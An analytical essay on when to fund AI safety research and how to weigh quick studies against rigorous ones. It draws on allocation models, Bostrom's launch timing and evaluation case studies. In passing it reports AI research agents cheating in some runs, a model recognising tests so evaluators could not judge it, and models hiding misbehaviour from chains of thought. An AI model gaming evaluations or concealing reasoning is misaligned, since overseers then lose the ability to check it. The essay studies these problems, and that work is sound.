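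Much of the disagreement is probably about what money is worth after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. Dickens assumes that if AGI turns out well, donors can still use leftover money to do good, so spending a dollar on research means giving up that later use. An earlier version of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value, and under its best schedule donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Even so, Dickens thought it more likely than not that donors who focus on the long-term future were spending too slowly.

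When a reader asked about labor, Dickens adapted the model to compare training new people with direct research. If recruiting and training returned 20 percent a year and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050. This takes Ord's advice to an extreme. If AGI came in 2040, many people would be trained, but none of them would have done any research. Dickens was unsure whether the model treated labor correctly.

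### Dividing a company's computing power

AI companies must divide computing power as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, examines a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. The period begins when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, it lasts 18 months, and the company spends that time with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers.

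Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where *K* is the company's total computing power, *x* is the share used for capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive that research is. Computing power doubles every six months. Because better AI does better research, φ rises tenfold over the period. The square root means that halving the research share slows progress to 71 percent of its usual pace. The company would then finish in 22 months instead of 18.

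Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later month less dangerous:

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

hazard = (danger at the current capability and pace) × e^(−S)

Here *s* is the share of computing power used for safety research, and the hazard is the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, given that control has not already been lost. Adding 0.69 to *S* takes about eight months at the usual 5 percent share and halves the hazard from then on. Doubling the share speeds up this learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning comes from models the company already has in use and needs no dedicated computing power.

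Gan finds that if the company takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, it should take most of it early, because knowledge gained in the first month protects the company for the rest of the period, not just the last few weeks. Customers also lose less early on, because one percent of the company's computing power in the first month is about an eighth as much as one percent in the last, and the models they use are not yet as good.

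The second reason depends on a questionable assumption in Gan's model, that researchers always learn the same amount from a given *share* of computing power, even though that share contains about eight times as much computing power by the end. If the part of safety research that uses computing power grew with the square root of the amount available, growth in computing power would no longer be a reason to spend early, but the first reason would still hold.

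In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Devoting 14.8 percent of computing power to safety research throughout reduces this chance to 58 percent. Devoting about 26 percent early and then returning to 5 percent reduces it to 52 percent for the same loss of service value. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third, gradually lowers that share, and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent.

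More than two thirds of the improvement comes from doing more safety research, and the rest comes from doing it early. One well-timed reduction achieves most of the benefit of front-loading, so a company would not need a complicated plan.

When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the best schedule reduces it to 14 percent. None of these figures is a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance from 75 to 40 percent, which is also the project's judgment.

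The company could also take computing power from capability research, which would delay new models and give safety researchers more time. In the main scenario, this adds less than one percentage point to the best schedule's improvement. Capability research becomes a better source of computing power than customer service if it uses more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so capability research's share could still be below 64 percent, but it suggests the company might do better to slow capability research than to give customers less.

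Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. Suppose a government wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any AI milestone by more than a year. The company could put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power would have quadrupled by then, so development would need only an eighth of it instead of half. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no plan could meet both limits. Later research might be more productive, but it could not reduce the risk in the months before it was done.

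### How long to wait for safer AI

The question of when to spend is closely related to how long to delay a dangerous system while research continues. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people die at the usual rate until someone launches superintelligence. A successful launch gives survivors much longer lives, while a failed one kills everyone. If the risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

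t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. Bostrom sets the death rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
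| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting to launch is worthwhile for longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers it from 50 to 49.5 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, half of whom a launch would have saved. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, research solves most of the problem quickly and further waiting gains little. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the first year lowers it from 50 to 45 percent, and waiting remains worthwhile for most of a decade.

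A pause and a research budget work best together. A pause achieves little when research is making almost no progress. More funding might make a pause worthwhile by speeding up research, so funders who hope for a pause should support research that can use the extra time.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which is why a 19 percent risk of killing everyone is acceptable under his formula. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future generations count. The 19 percent figure also assumes an enormous gain, from about 40 more years of life to 1,400.

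A more detailed version of the model supports saving some of the budget. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. In many scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it widely. A waiting period before internal use, like the one Amodei proposed, would be such a pause. Researchers would need money, computing power and access ready when it began, because they could otherwise spend much of the pause applying for grants.

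### Leaving the research to AI

Perhaps the strongest reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the safety research. If AI lets a dollar buy twice as much research two years from now, saving the dollar is like earning 41 percent a year, far more than any investment return in the models above.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI could already do some of this work. The study covered ten problems, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing ways to retrain a small model, trying them and sharing the results. Separate tests checked that the retrained models had kept their other abilities.

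The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. For each of the seven problems these ideas covered, the AI researchers found a better method than the best human idea, in an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison was uneven because people had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and improve it, while the AI's best result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. But each AI researcher cost only about $4 an hour. Five working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours.

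Evidence on ordinary technical work is weaker. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more valuable AI made their work. In its summary, METR reported median answers of 1.4 to 2 times but gave reasons to doubt such large gains. METR's experiment with software developers probably understates the gains. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed work where AI would have helped most.

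Data from AI companies also suggest large gains. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that this implied individual researchers were more than twice as productive. Epoch AI looked at 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, partly because engineers would have built less without AI.

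These studies mostly measure coding or workers' own impressions, and none measures safety research separately. The Decoder reports that METR still wants a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI.

The main scenario in Gan's model assumes that capability research becomes ten times as productive over the 18 months while safety research becomes no more productive, which seems too pessimistic. If the productivity of safety research grew along with capability, it would have to more than triple over the period for later spending to be better at any point. Even a tenfold increase would not favor waiting during roughly the first 11 months, because most of the gains in capability come near the end. A funder who waited for the most productive AI would leave the earlier months less protected.

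Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more advanced AI can give safety researchers better systems to study and better help. But they argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation before the next arrives. Money saved for the best AI researchers is of little use if there is no time left to spend it.

### What people need to do first

The most serious objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the AI's research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI is not deliberately sabotaging the work. Some questions are easy to check, such as whether a program runs, but others require judgment, such as whether good behavior in tests means that a much more powerful model will be safe. People are often wrong about questions of the second kind,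 and an AI that learns from their approval may learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

Combining many results does not necessarily help. Suppose ten tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If one AI designed all the tests and they share a blind spot, that chance could still be 20 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more errors than human research because the AI researchers have the same weights and training.

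In most sciences, later work can correct such mistakes, but in AI safety the first clear sign of one might be a catastrophe caused by a model that everyone had thought was safe. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems to be reliable at hard-to-check tasks before people depend on them for safety research. Researchers could train the systems on easier tasks and predict whether the skill carries over, or break hard questions into parts that people can judge. They have not yet shown that either method works well enough.

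This objection does not count much against Chen and colleagues' work, because they chose problems with established tests. Their results show how early human work makes later AI research more useful. The AI researchers needed several good tests for each problem, because the methods they developed using only one did not generalize. They also needed supervision, since Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

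Funders can delay some kinds of research but not others. Fixing a measurable fault in a particular model will probably be cheaper later, when AI can try hundreds of methods in a few days. Good tests and ways to check an AI's judgment have to exist before then, and researchers may need years to develop them. Funders should pay for that work early and reserve some money to study the most advanced systems once they exist.

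### Where the models disagree

The models answer somewhat different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. The table shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Cook and Corlouer | Dickens | Gan's allocation model | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model schedules | Donors' spending | Donors' spending | A company's computing power | The launch of superintelligence |
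| When advanced AI arrives | Uncertain, with a median of 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Uncertain, with a median of 2050 in the main case | After 18 months at full speed | Whenever people choose to launch it, in the basic version |
| What grows during a wait | Money, by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later | Money, through investment | Computing power, which doubles every six months | Safety, at a steady rate in the basic version |
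| Whether safety research goes out of date | Yes, by about 3% a year | No | No | No |
| Whether better AI makes safety research more productive | Not in the standard case | No | Not in the main scenario | Yes, in the detailed version, mainly in the first year or so after AGI exists |
| What has value after AGI arrives | Only that AGI went well | Money left over, if AGI went well | Services to customers | Longer and better lives for people alive today |
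| Result | Spend 5–35% of capital a year | Spend at most 3–5% a year | Start with over a third of computing power in safety research, then reduce it to 5% | Wait longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate |

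## How to weigh speed against rigor

A funder who has decided how much to spend this year still has to choose which studies to fund. A quick study is more likely than a careful one to finish in time for someone to use the answer, but its answer is less likely to be right. A short calculation can show whether speed or rigor matters more in a given case.

### A calculation for one study

The formula below is a simple illustration, and its numbers are invented.

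Value = S × (q × V − (1 − q) × H)

*S* is the chance that the decision is still open when the study ends, and *q* is the chance that the finding is right. *V* is the benefit of acting on a right finding, and *H* is the harm of acting on a wrong one. A study that ends after the decision has closed has a value of zero.

Suppose a two-month study has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time and a 70 percent chance of being right. A twelve-month study of the same question has a 95 percent chance of being right but only a 30 percent chance of finishing in time. If V is 100 and H is 50, their values are:

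Two months: 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50) = 49.5

Twelve months: 0.3 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50) = 27.75

The fast study is much better. But if acting on a wrong finding did four times as much harm (H = 200), the slow study would be better, by 25.5 to 9. The two are equally good when H is about 135.

The result depends just as much on how long the decision stays open. If the slow study had an 80 percent chance of finishing in time and H was 50, it would come out ahead, 74 to 49.5. It would then be the better choice no matter how little harm a mistake did.

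The case for rigor gets stronger when the harm of a wrong answer (H) grows relative to the benefit of a right one (V). High stakes alone are not a reason to go slowly, because if V and H both rise tenfold, the values of both studies also rise tenfold and the same study remains the better choice.

Nobody can know S or q exactly in advance, but a funder can work out how precise the estimates need to be. With H at 50, the slow study is the better choice if it has more than about a 54 percent chance of finishing in time, so the funder only has to judge whether the decision is more likely than not to stay open for a year.

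A study could also take somewhere between two and twelve months. Suppose two more weeks of checking raised the fast study's chance of being right from 70 to 85 percent and lowered its chance of finishing in time from 90 to 85 percent. It would then be worth about 66 if H is 50 and 47 if H is 200, more than either of the original studies in both cases.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the full harm of every mistake, but other researchers may correct a mistake before it does all that harm. If corrections halved the harm from the fast study's mistakes, H for that study would fall from 200 to 100, and the fast study would beat the slow one by 36 to 25.5.

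A mistake can also damage a team's reputation. Suppose a company acts on one wrong finding and then ignores a later correct one worth 100. That would raise H from 50 to 150, and the slow study would be worth more than the fast one, 26.25 to 22.5.

The formula also treats all mistakes alike, but a study can make two kinds. A false alarm is a finding that a safe model is dangerous, and false reassurance is a finding that a dangerous model is safe. Suppose the harm from a false alarm is 20, because it delays a release by a few weeks, and the harm from false reassurance is 300, because it lets a dangerous model out. If the fast study's mistakes are equally likely to be of either kind, its value is 0.9 × (70 − 0.15 × 20 − 0.15 × 300) = 19.8. If nine in ten are false alarms, the value rises to about 50. If nine in ten are false reassurances, it falls to about −10, and the company would do better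 with no study.

Short tests of AI models probably produce more false reassurance than false alarms, because completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, while a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. More time can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a worrying result.

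A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. This is why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it had found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated, so Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, adds that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Apollo avoided giving false reassurance by not reporting the good behavior as a pass, but Anthropic then released the model without a verdict from Apollo.

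The harm from false reassurance also depends on what would have happened without the study. If a company was going to release the model anyway, a study that wrongly finds the model safe changes little unless it leads the company to drop other safeguards. If the company would otherwise have held the model back, the mistaken finding causes the release.

### Quick and slow tests of chemicals

Chemical regulators face a similar choice, which researchers have studied in much more detail. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical that 350 million people are exposed to. One takes a year and costs $5,000, while the other takes five years and costs $5 million but gives a more precise answer.

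They first assumed that the regulator knew almost nothing about the chemical, so that estimates of its toxicity spanned a factor of ten million. The quick test would narrow this to a factor of 10,000, and the slow test to a factor of 100. If results were instant, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion to a regulator who acts only when confident that the risk is above a set limit. But people remain exposed while the tests run. After subtracting the cost of this delay, the slow test was worth $23.1 billion and the quick one $28.9 billion.

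The slow test did better when the regulator already knew more. If the initial estimates spanned a factor of only 100,000, the quick test added little to what the regulator already knew. Precision mattered most when the risk was moderate, because both tests led to the same decision when it was very low or very high.

The same pattern probably holds for AI. When developers introduce a new kind of model, even a rough study can rule out many possibilities. Once several rough studies exist, another one adds less, and a funder should be more willing to wait for a precise answer.

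The US Environmental Protection Agency used this method to compare two ways of assessing real chemicals, one based on a five-day animal study and the other on a two-year study. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, the process based on the five-day study was better in most scenarios. The agency developed that process itself, but it also reports that the quick results agreed well with those of traditional animal studies. Few quick methods in AI safety have been checked against slower ones in a similar way.

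People who use evidence may be more cautious than these calculations suggest. *Trading certainty for speed* (Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 325 health officials, medical guideline writers and other users of evidence. It asked what extra risk of a wrong answer they would accept to get a review of the evidence in 3 months instead of 18. The median answer was 10 percent, even though the researchers had chosen 18 months so that waiting would not be a realistic option.

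If these people had used the formula above, a review would have stopped being worth having at an error rate of 10 percent. That implies 0.9 × V = 0.1 × H, so a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one did good. They would have rejected the two-month study, which had a 30 percent chance of error. Probably few of them reasoned this way, and the scenarios were hypothetical. Still, a funder should ask the people who will use a study how much error they can tolerate, because they may ignore a result that the funder considers good enough.

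### What counts as good enough

For *We can evaluate rapidly, but should we?*, Ellins, Daniel and Sidhu (2025) interviewed 11 researchers and four funders who do or fund rapid evaluations of health services about how they weigh speed against rigor. The interviews took place in late 2021, and nearly all the participants worked in England. Rapid evaluations usually have a deadline, for instance because a hospital service will expand on a set date or is changing so fast that late results would be obsolete.

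One researcher said the best evidence is "the evidence that's there when you need it". The interviewees often said they aimed for "good enough" evidence, meaning evidence reliable enough for the decision at hand. By this standard, the same study could be good enough for adjusting a new service but not for closing it.

Some teams saved time by leaving out whatever would take too long to study, such as effects that appear only after a year. One team wanted to talk to patients in a mental health setting but could not get approval in time, so it went ahead without them. Other teams asked a narrower question and answered it rigorously, or used lighter methods, such as recruiting whoever was easiest to reach.

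Narrowing the question is usually the safest of these shortcuts, because readers can see what the study did not cover, whereas a poor sample is harder to notice. The interviewees worried most that hurried recruitment would favor the better-run services and the people who were easiest to find. AI safety researchers run a similar risk when they study only the small open models they can get quickly.

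The interviewees thought research shouldn't be rushed on high-stakes questions that needed very reliable evidence, and their usual example was patient safety. Some also advised against rushing when nobody urgently needed the answer, because rapid work is stressful for researchers and participants. Others pointed out that a summary of existing research might help a decision-maker more than a hurried new study.

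The advice on patient safety makes sense for a treatment that is not yet in use, since a wrong finding could expose patients to harm. If patients are already getting a treatment that may be dangerous, a slow study also puts them at risk. A quick warning could be better, even with a fair chance that it is a false alarm.

Many interviewees also said that people did not always use findings that arrived on time. In the formula, this would lower the value of both fast and slow studies. The same study would still have the higher value, but by a smaller margin, so it would make sense to give up less for speed.

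All the interviewees worked on rapid evaluation, so they probably favored it more than other researchers would. Ellins and colleagues recorded the interviewees' opinions but did not check whether their rapid evaluations had been right. Direct comparisons of quick and slow analysis are rare. They cite one in which researchers analyzed the same interviews both ways. The results and recommendations overlapped considerably, but the quick analysis was less detailed.

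### Preparing before a question becomes urgent

A standing team with a prepared protocol can save months of setup. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, some UK studies finished too late to affect patients' care. The National Institute for Health Research then funded nine studies to be ready for the next pandemic. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) explains that the teams designed their studies, got permission to run them and put them on standby.

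*The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight of the portfolio's nine projects were running or starting up within weeks of COVID-19 becoming a pandemic. One of the eight was a steroid trial for influenza, which became the dexamethasone part of RECOVERY. This helps explain how RECOVERY could be both fast and rigorous.

The steroid trial's team had also rehearsed. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial run in which a junior doctor played a patient. It cost £1,995 and revealed two problems. The person who had to approve the drug supplies was away with no replacement, and the trial unit's stock system required the hospital pharmacy to unpack boxes whose order was part of the random assignment. By contrast, researchers in the 2009 pandemic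 started a steroid trial two to three weeks after the peak and recruited only 26 of the 438 patients they needed.

The United States had no shared plan ready in 2020. *Preparing better* reports that the country's main program for testing COVID-19 treatments took from April to August to implement its first large trial plans. By then, many hospitals were running their own small trials, which stretched their staff and delayed the large trials.

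Prepared studies can still fail. The ninth UK study depended on a national health survey that stopped its fieldwork because of social distancing. Standby studies also need upkeep. Simpson and colleagues report that hospital research offices kept trying to close them, and that doctors were abandoning the record system one study relied on. AI evaluators would have to update their tests much more often, because models change faster than hospitals do. A prepared test is also of little use if nobody foresaw the new risk.

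An analysis plan agreed in advance saves time once the data arrive and prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks best. Two of the UK teams automated their analysis so that substitutes could run it if the researchers fell ill. This shows that a plan can make a study less dependent on particular people, but not that it makes the results more accurate.

A plan can also include rules for stopping. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* describes trials in which researchers check the results at set points and stop recruiting when more patients would no longer be worth the cost. This doesn't work if outcomes take so long to appear that all the patients have joined before the first useful results. Similarly, an AI evaluator and a developer could agree before a test on which result would delay the release.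 If the model then did something unexpected, the evaluator would have to go beyond the plan and should say so.

Outside evaluators with a ready team and a good plan still cannot start until the developer gives them access to the model, so they need that access early. The longest continuous access that OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

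More detailed access to a model can partly make up for a lack of time. For example, if evaluators can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they can estimate its abilities more accurately than from its answers alone. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving the deepest access, including to a model's internal activity, for cases such as a very large jump in ability or a release that depends on the test results.

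Deeper access could help someone steal a model or copy its design, though Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries would probably control this risk. Early access can also mislead evaluators if the developer changes the model a lot before release, so testing again afterward would help. The US government's AI testing center made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that cover tests before and after release, according to HPCwire.

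### Checking and extending quick results

Researchers can share preliminary results before the full study is finished, so that decision-makers don't have to wait for the final report. For example, METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the model's release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Publishing early results can backfire if they remove the reason to finish the study. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* discusses regulators who approve drugs on early trial data. Such approvals can be costly or difficult to reverse, and the manufacturer may lose its incentive to provide more evidence. An AI company with a favorable preliminary report might also see no need for the final one. A funder could reduce this risk by holding back part of the grant until the team publishes the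 full results.

Paying another team to repeat a study helps catch errors that nobody would otherwise look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists replication as one way for outsiders to check a developer's own tests. The second team needs the same model, so developers would have to keep old models available to researchers after replacing them.

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors paid replication catches in AI safety research. Repeating an experiment exactly also repeats any flaw in its design. A team that reran Apple's unsolvable river-crossing puzzles would have marked the models wrong again. METR learned more about chains of thought by giving models harder hints than by repeating the original test. The replicating team should therefore have the time and money to change the experiment.

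A funder can also start with a small, short grant and follow it with a larger one if the idea works. This gets money out quickly without committing much to an untested project. The UK's COVID-19 program grew similarly. Its first rapid call had an initial budget of £20 million and stayed open for nine days. The 58 applications went to a panel on March 2, 2020, according to Chinnery and colleagues. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, an overview of the research response, says that the early calls "pump-primed" work on vaccines and treatments, and that the government launched a program of National Core Studies in October.

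That experience does not show whether small grants are a good way to find the teams that deserve large ones. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eight studies of changes to how funders assess applications. Shorter forms and smaller panels saved time and money, but the studies had not adequately measured the effect on the quality of review. None of them tested small grants followed by larger ones. The method would fail if the team broke up before the second grant arrived. It could also favor projects that produce something quickly over those that need a year to show results.

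### The case for rigor and the case for speed

People who would put rigor first can point out that a wrong finding may shape policy long after other researchers have refuted it. The journal took four years to retract the first hydroxychloroquine study, for example, and hospitals meanwhile ran many trials of a drug that did not help. A wrong finding may also make people less willing to listen to the next team. Ellins and colleagues repeat an old warning that rapid methods could be "over-sold, too rapidly adopted, badly done, and then discredited".

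Urgent studies also displace other research. In March 2020 the UK's clinical research network stopped setting up new sites for studies that were not national COVID-19 priorities, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*. The pause was probably justified for trials like RECOVERY, but a hurried study that nobody could rely on would have kept staff from doing better research.

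The main argument for speed is that decision-makers act even when they have no findings. British governments chose among many measures to limit the spread of COVID-19, often with little evidence about each one. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reviewed research published up to January 2024 and still found the evidence on individual measures weak. For 11 kinds of measure, including ventilation and testing people without symptoms, the only UK evidence came from models. A quick, imperfect field study in 2020 could have improved on that evidence.

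Careful preparation can also delay a study past the point when it would have been useful. Researchers in Japan and the Philippines set out to measure how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. *Experience conducting COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the Japanese team published in time to inform policy. In the Philippines, ethical approval and legal agreements took so long that the study began just after the Omicron surge, when recruiting patients was difficult.

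IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said that government reviews of new AI models should take "a few days or a few weeks", according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Reviews this short would delay releases less, but they would also limit evaluators mostly to tests they had already prepared.

The argument for speed is most convincing when people will act without evidence, as governments did in 2020. It is weaker when they would otherwise be cautious, because a poor study could lead them into a mistake.

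### A test before release and a study of training

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks and wants to know whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Outside evaluators can run prepared tests in two weeks, with a 90 percent chance of reporting in time. Their result has a 75 percent chance of being right, a 20 percent chance of being falsely reassuring and a 5 percent chance of being a false alarm. A three-month study would change those chances to 95, 4 and 1 percent, but there is only a 10 percent chance that the company will still be undecided when the study ends. These numbers are also invented, with V at 100 and the harm from a false alarm at 20.

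If the company would release the model anyway, false reassurance adds fairly little harm, perhaps 50. The two-week test is then worth 0.9 × (75 − 0.2 × 50 − 0.05 × 20) = 57.6, and the three-month study is worth about 9.

If the company would release the model only after a pass, false reassurance causes the release, and the resulting harm might be 500. The two-week test is then worth −23, and the three-month study is worth about 7. If the company agreed to wait for the study, the study's chance of being in time would rise to perhaps 90 percent and its value to 67, minus the losses from waiting.

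The company could still use the two-week test as a first check. It could stop the release at once if the evaluators found a danger, and would wait for the longer study if they found none.

Suppose a developer rewards its models for polite answers and wants to know whether this also teaches them to leave signs of misbehavior out of their chains of thought. A two-month study of small models has a 90 percent chance of finishing before the developer decides whether to keep the reward, and a 60 percent chance of being right. A twelve-month study that covers larger models and repeated rounds of training has a 90 percent chance of being right. The developer can change its rewards each time it trains a new model, so the decision has perhaps a 70 percent chance of still being open after a year. A wrong finding could lead the developer to give up a useful method or keep a harmful one, so H is 100.

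The fast study is worth 0.9 × (60 − 40) = 18, and the slow one 0.7 × (90 − 10) = 56. The slow study remains the better choice unless its chance of being in time falls below about 23 percent, which could happen if the developer built its later training methods around the same rewards. The calculation leaves out any harm from models the developer trains during the year. If the small models show a clear effect after two months, the researchers should tell the developer then and carry on with the larger ones.
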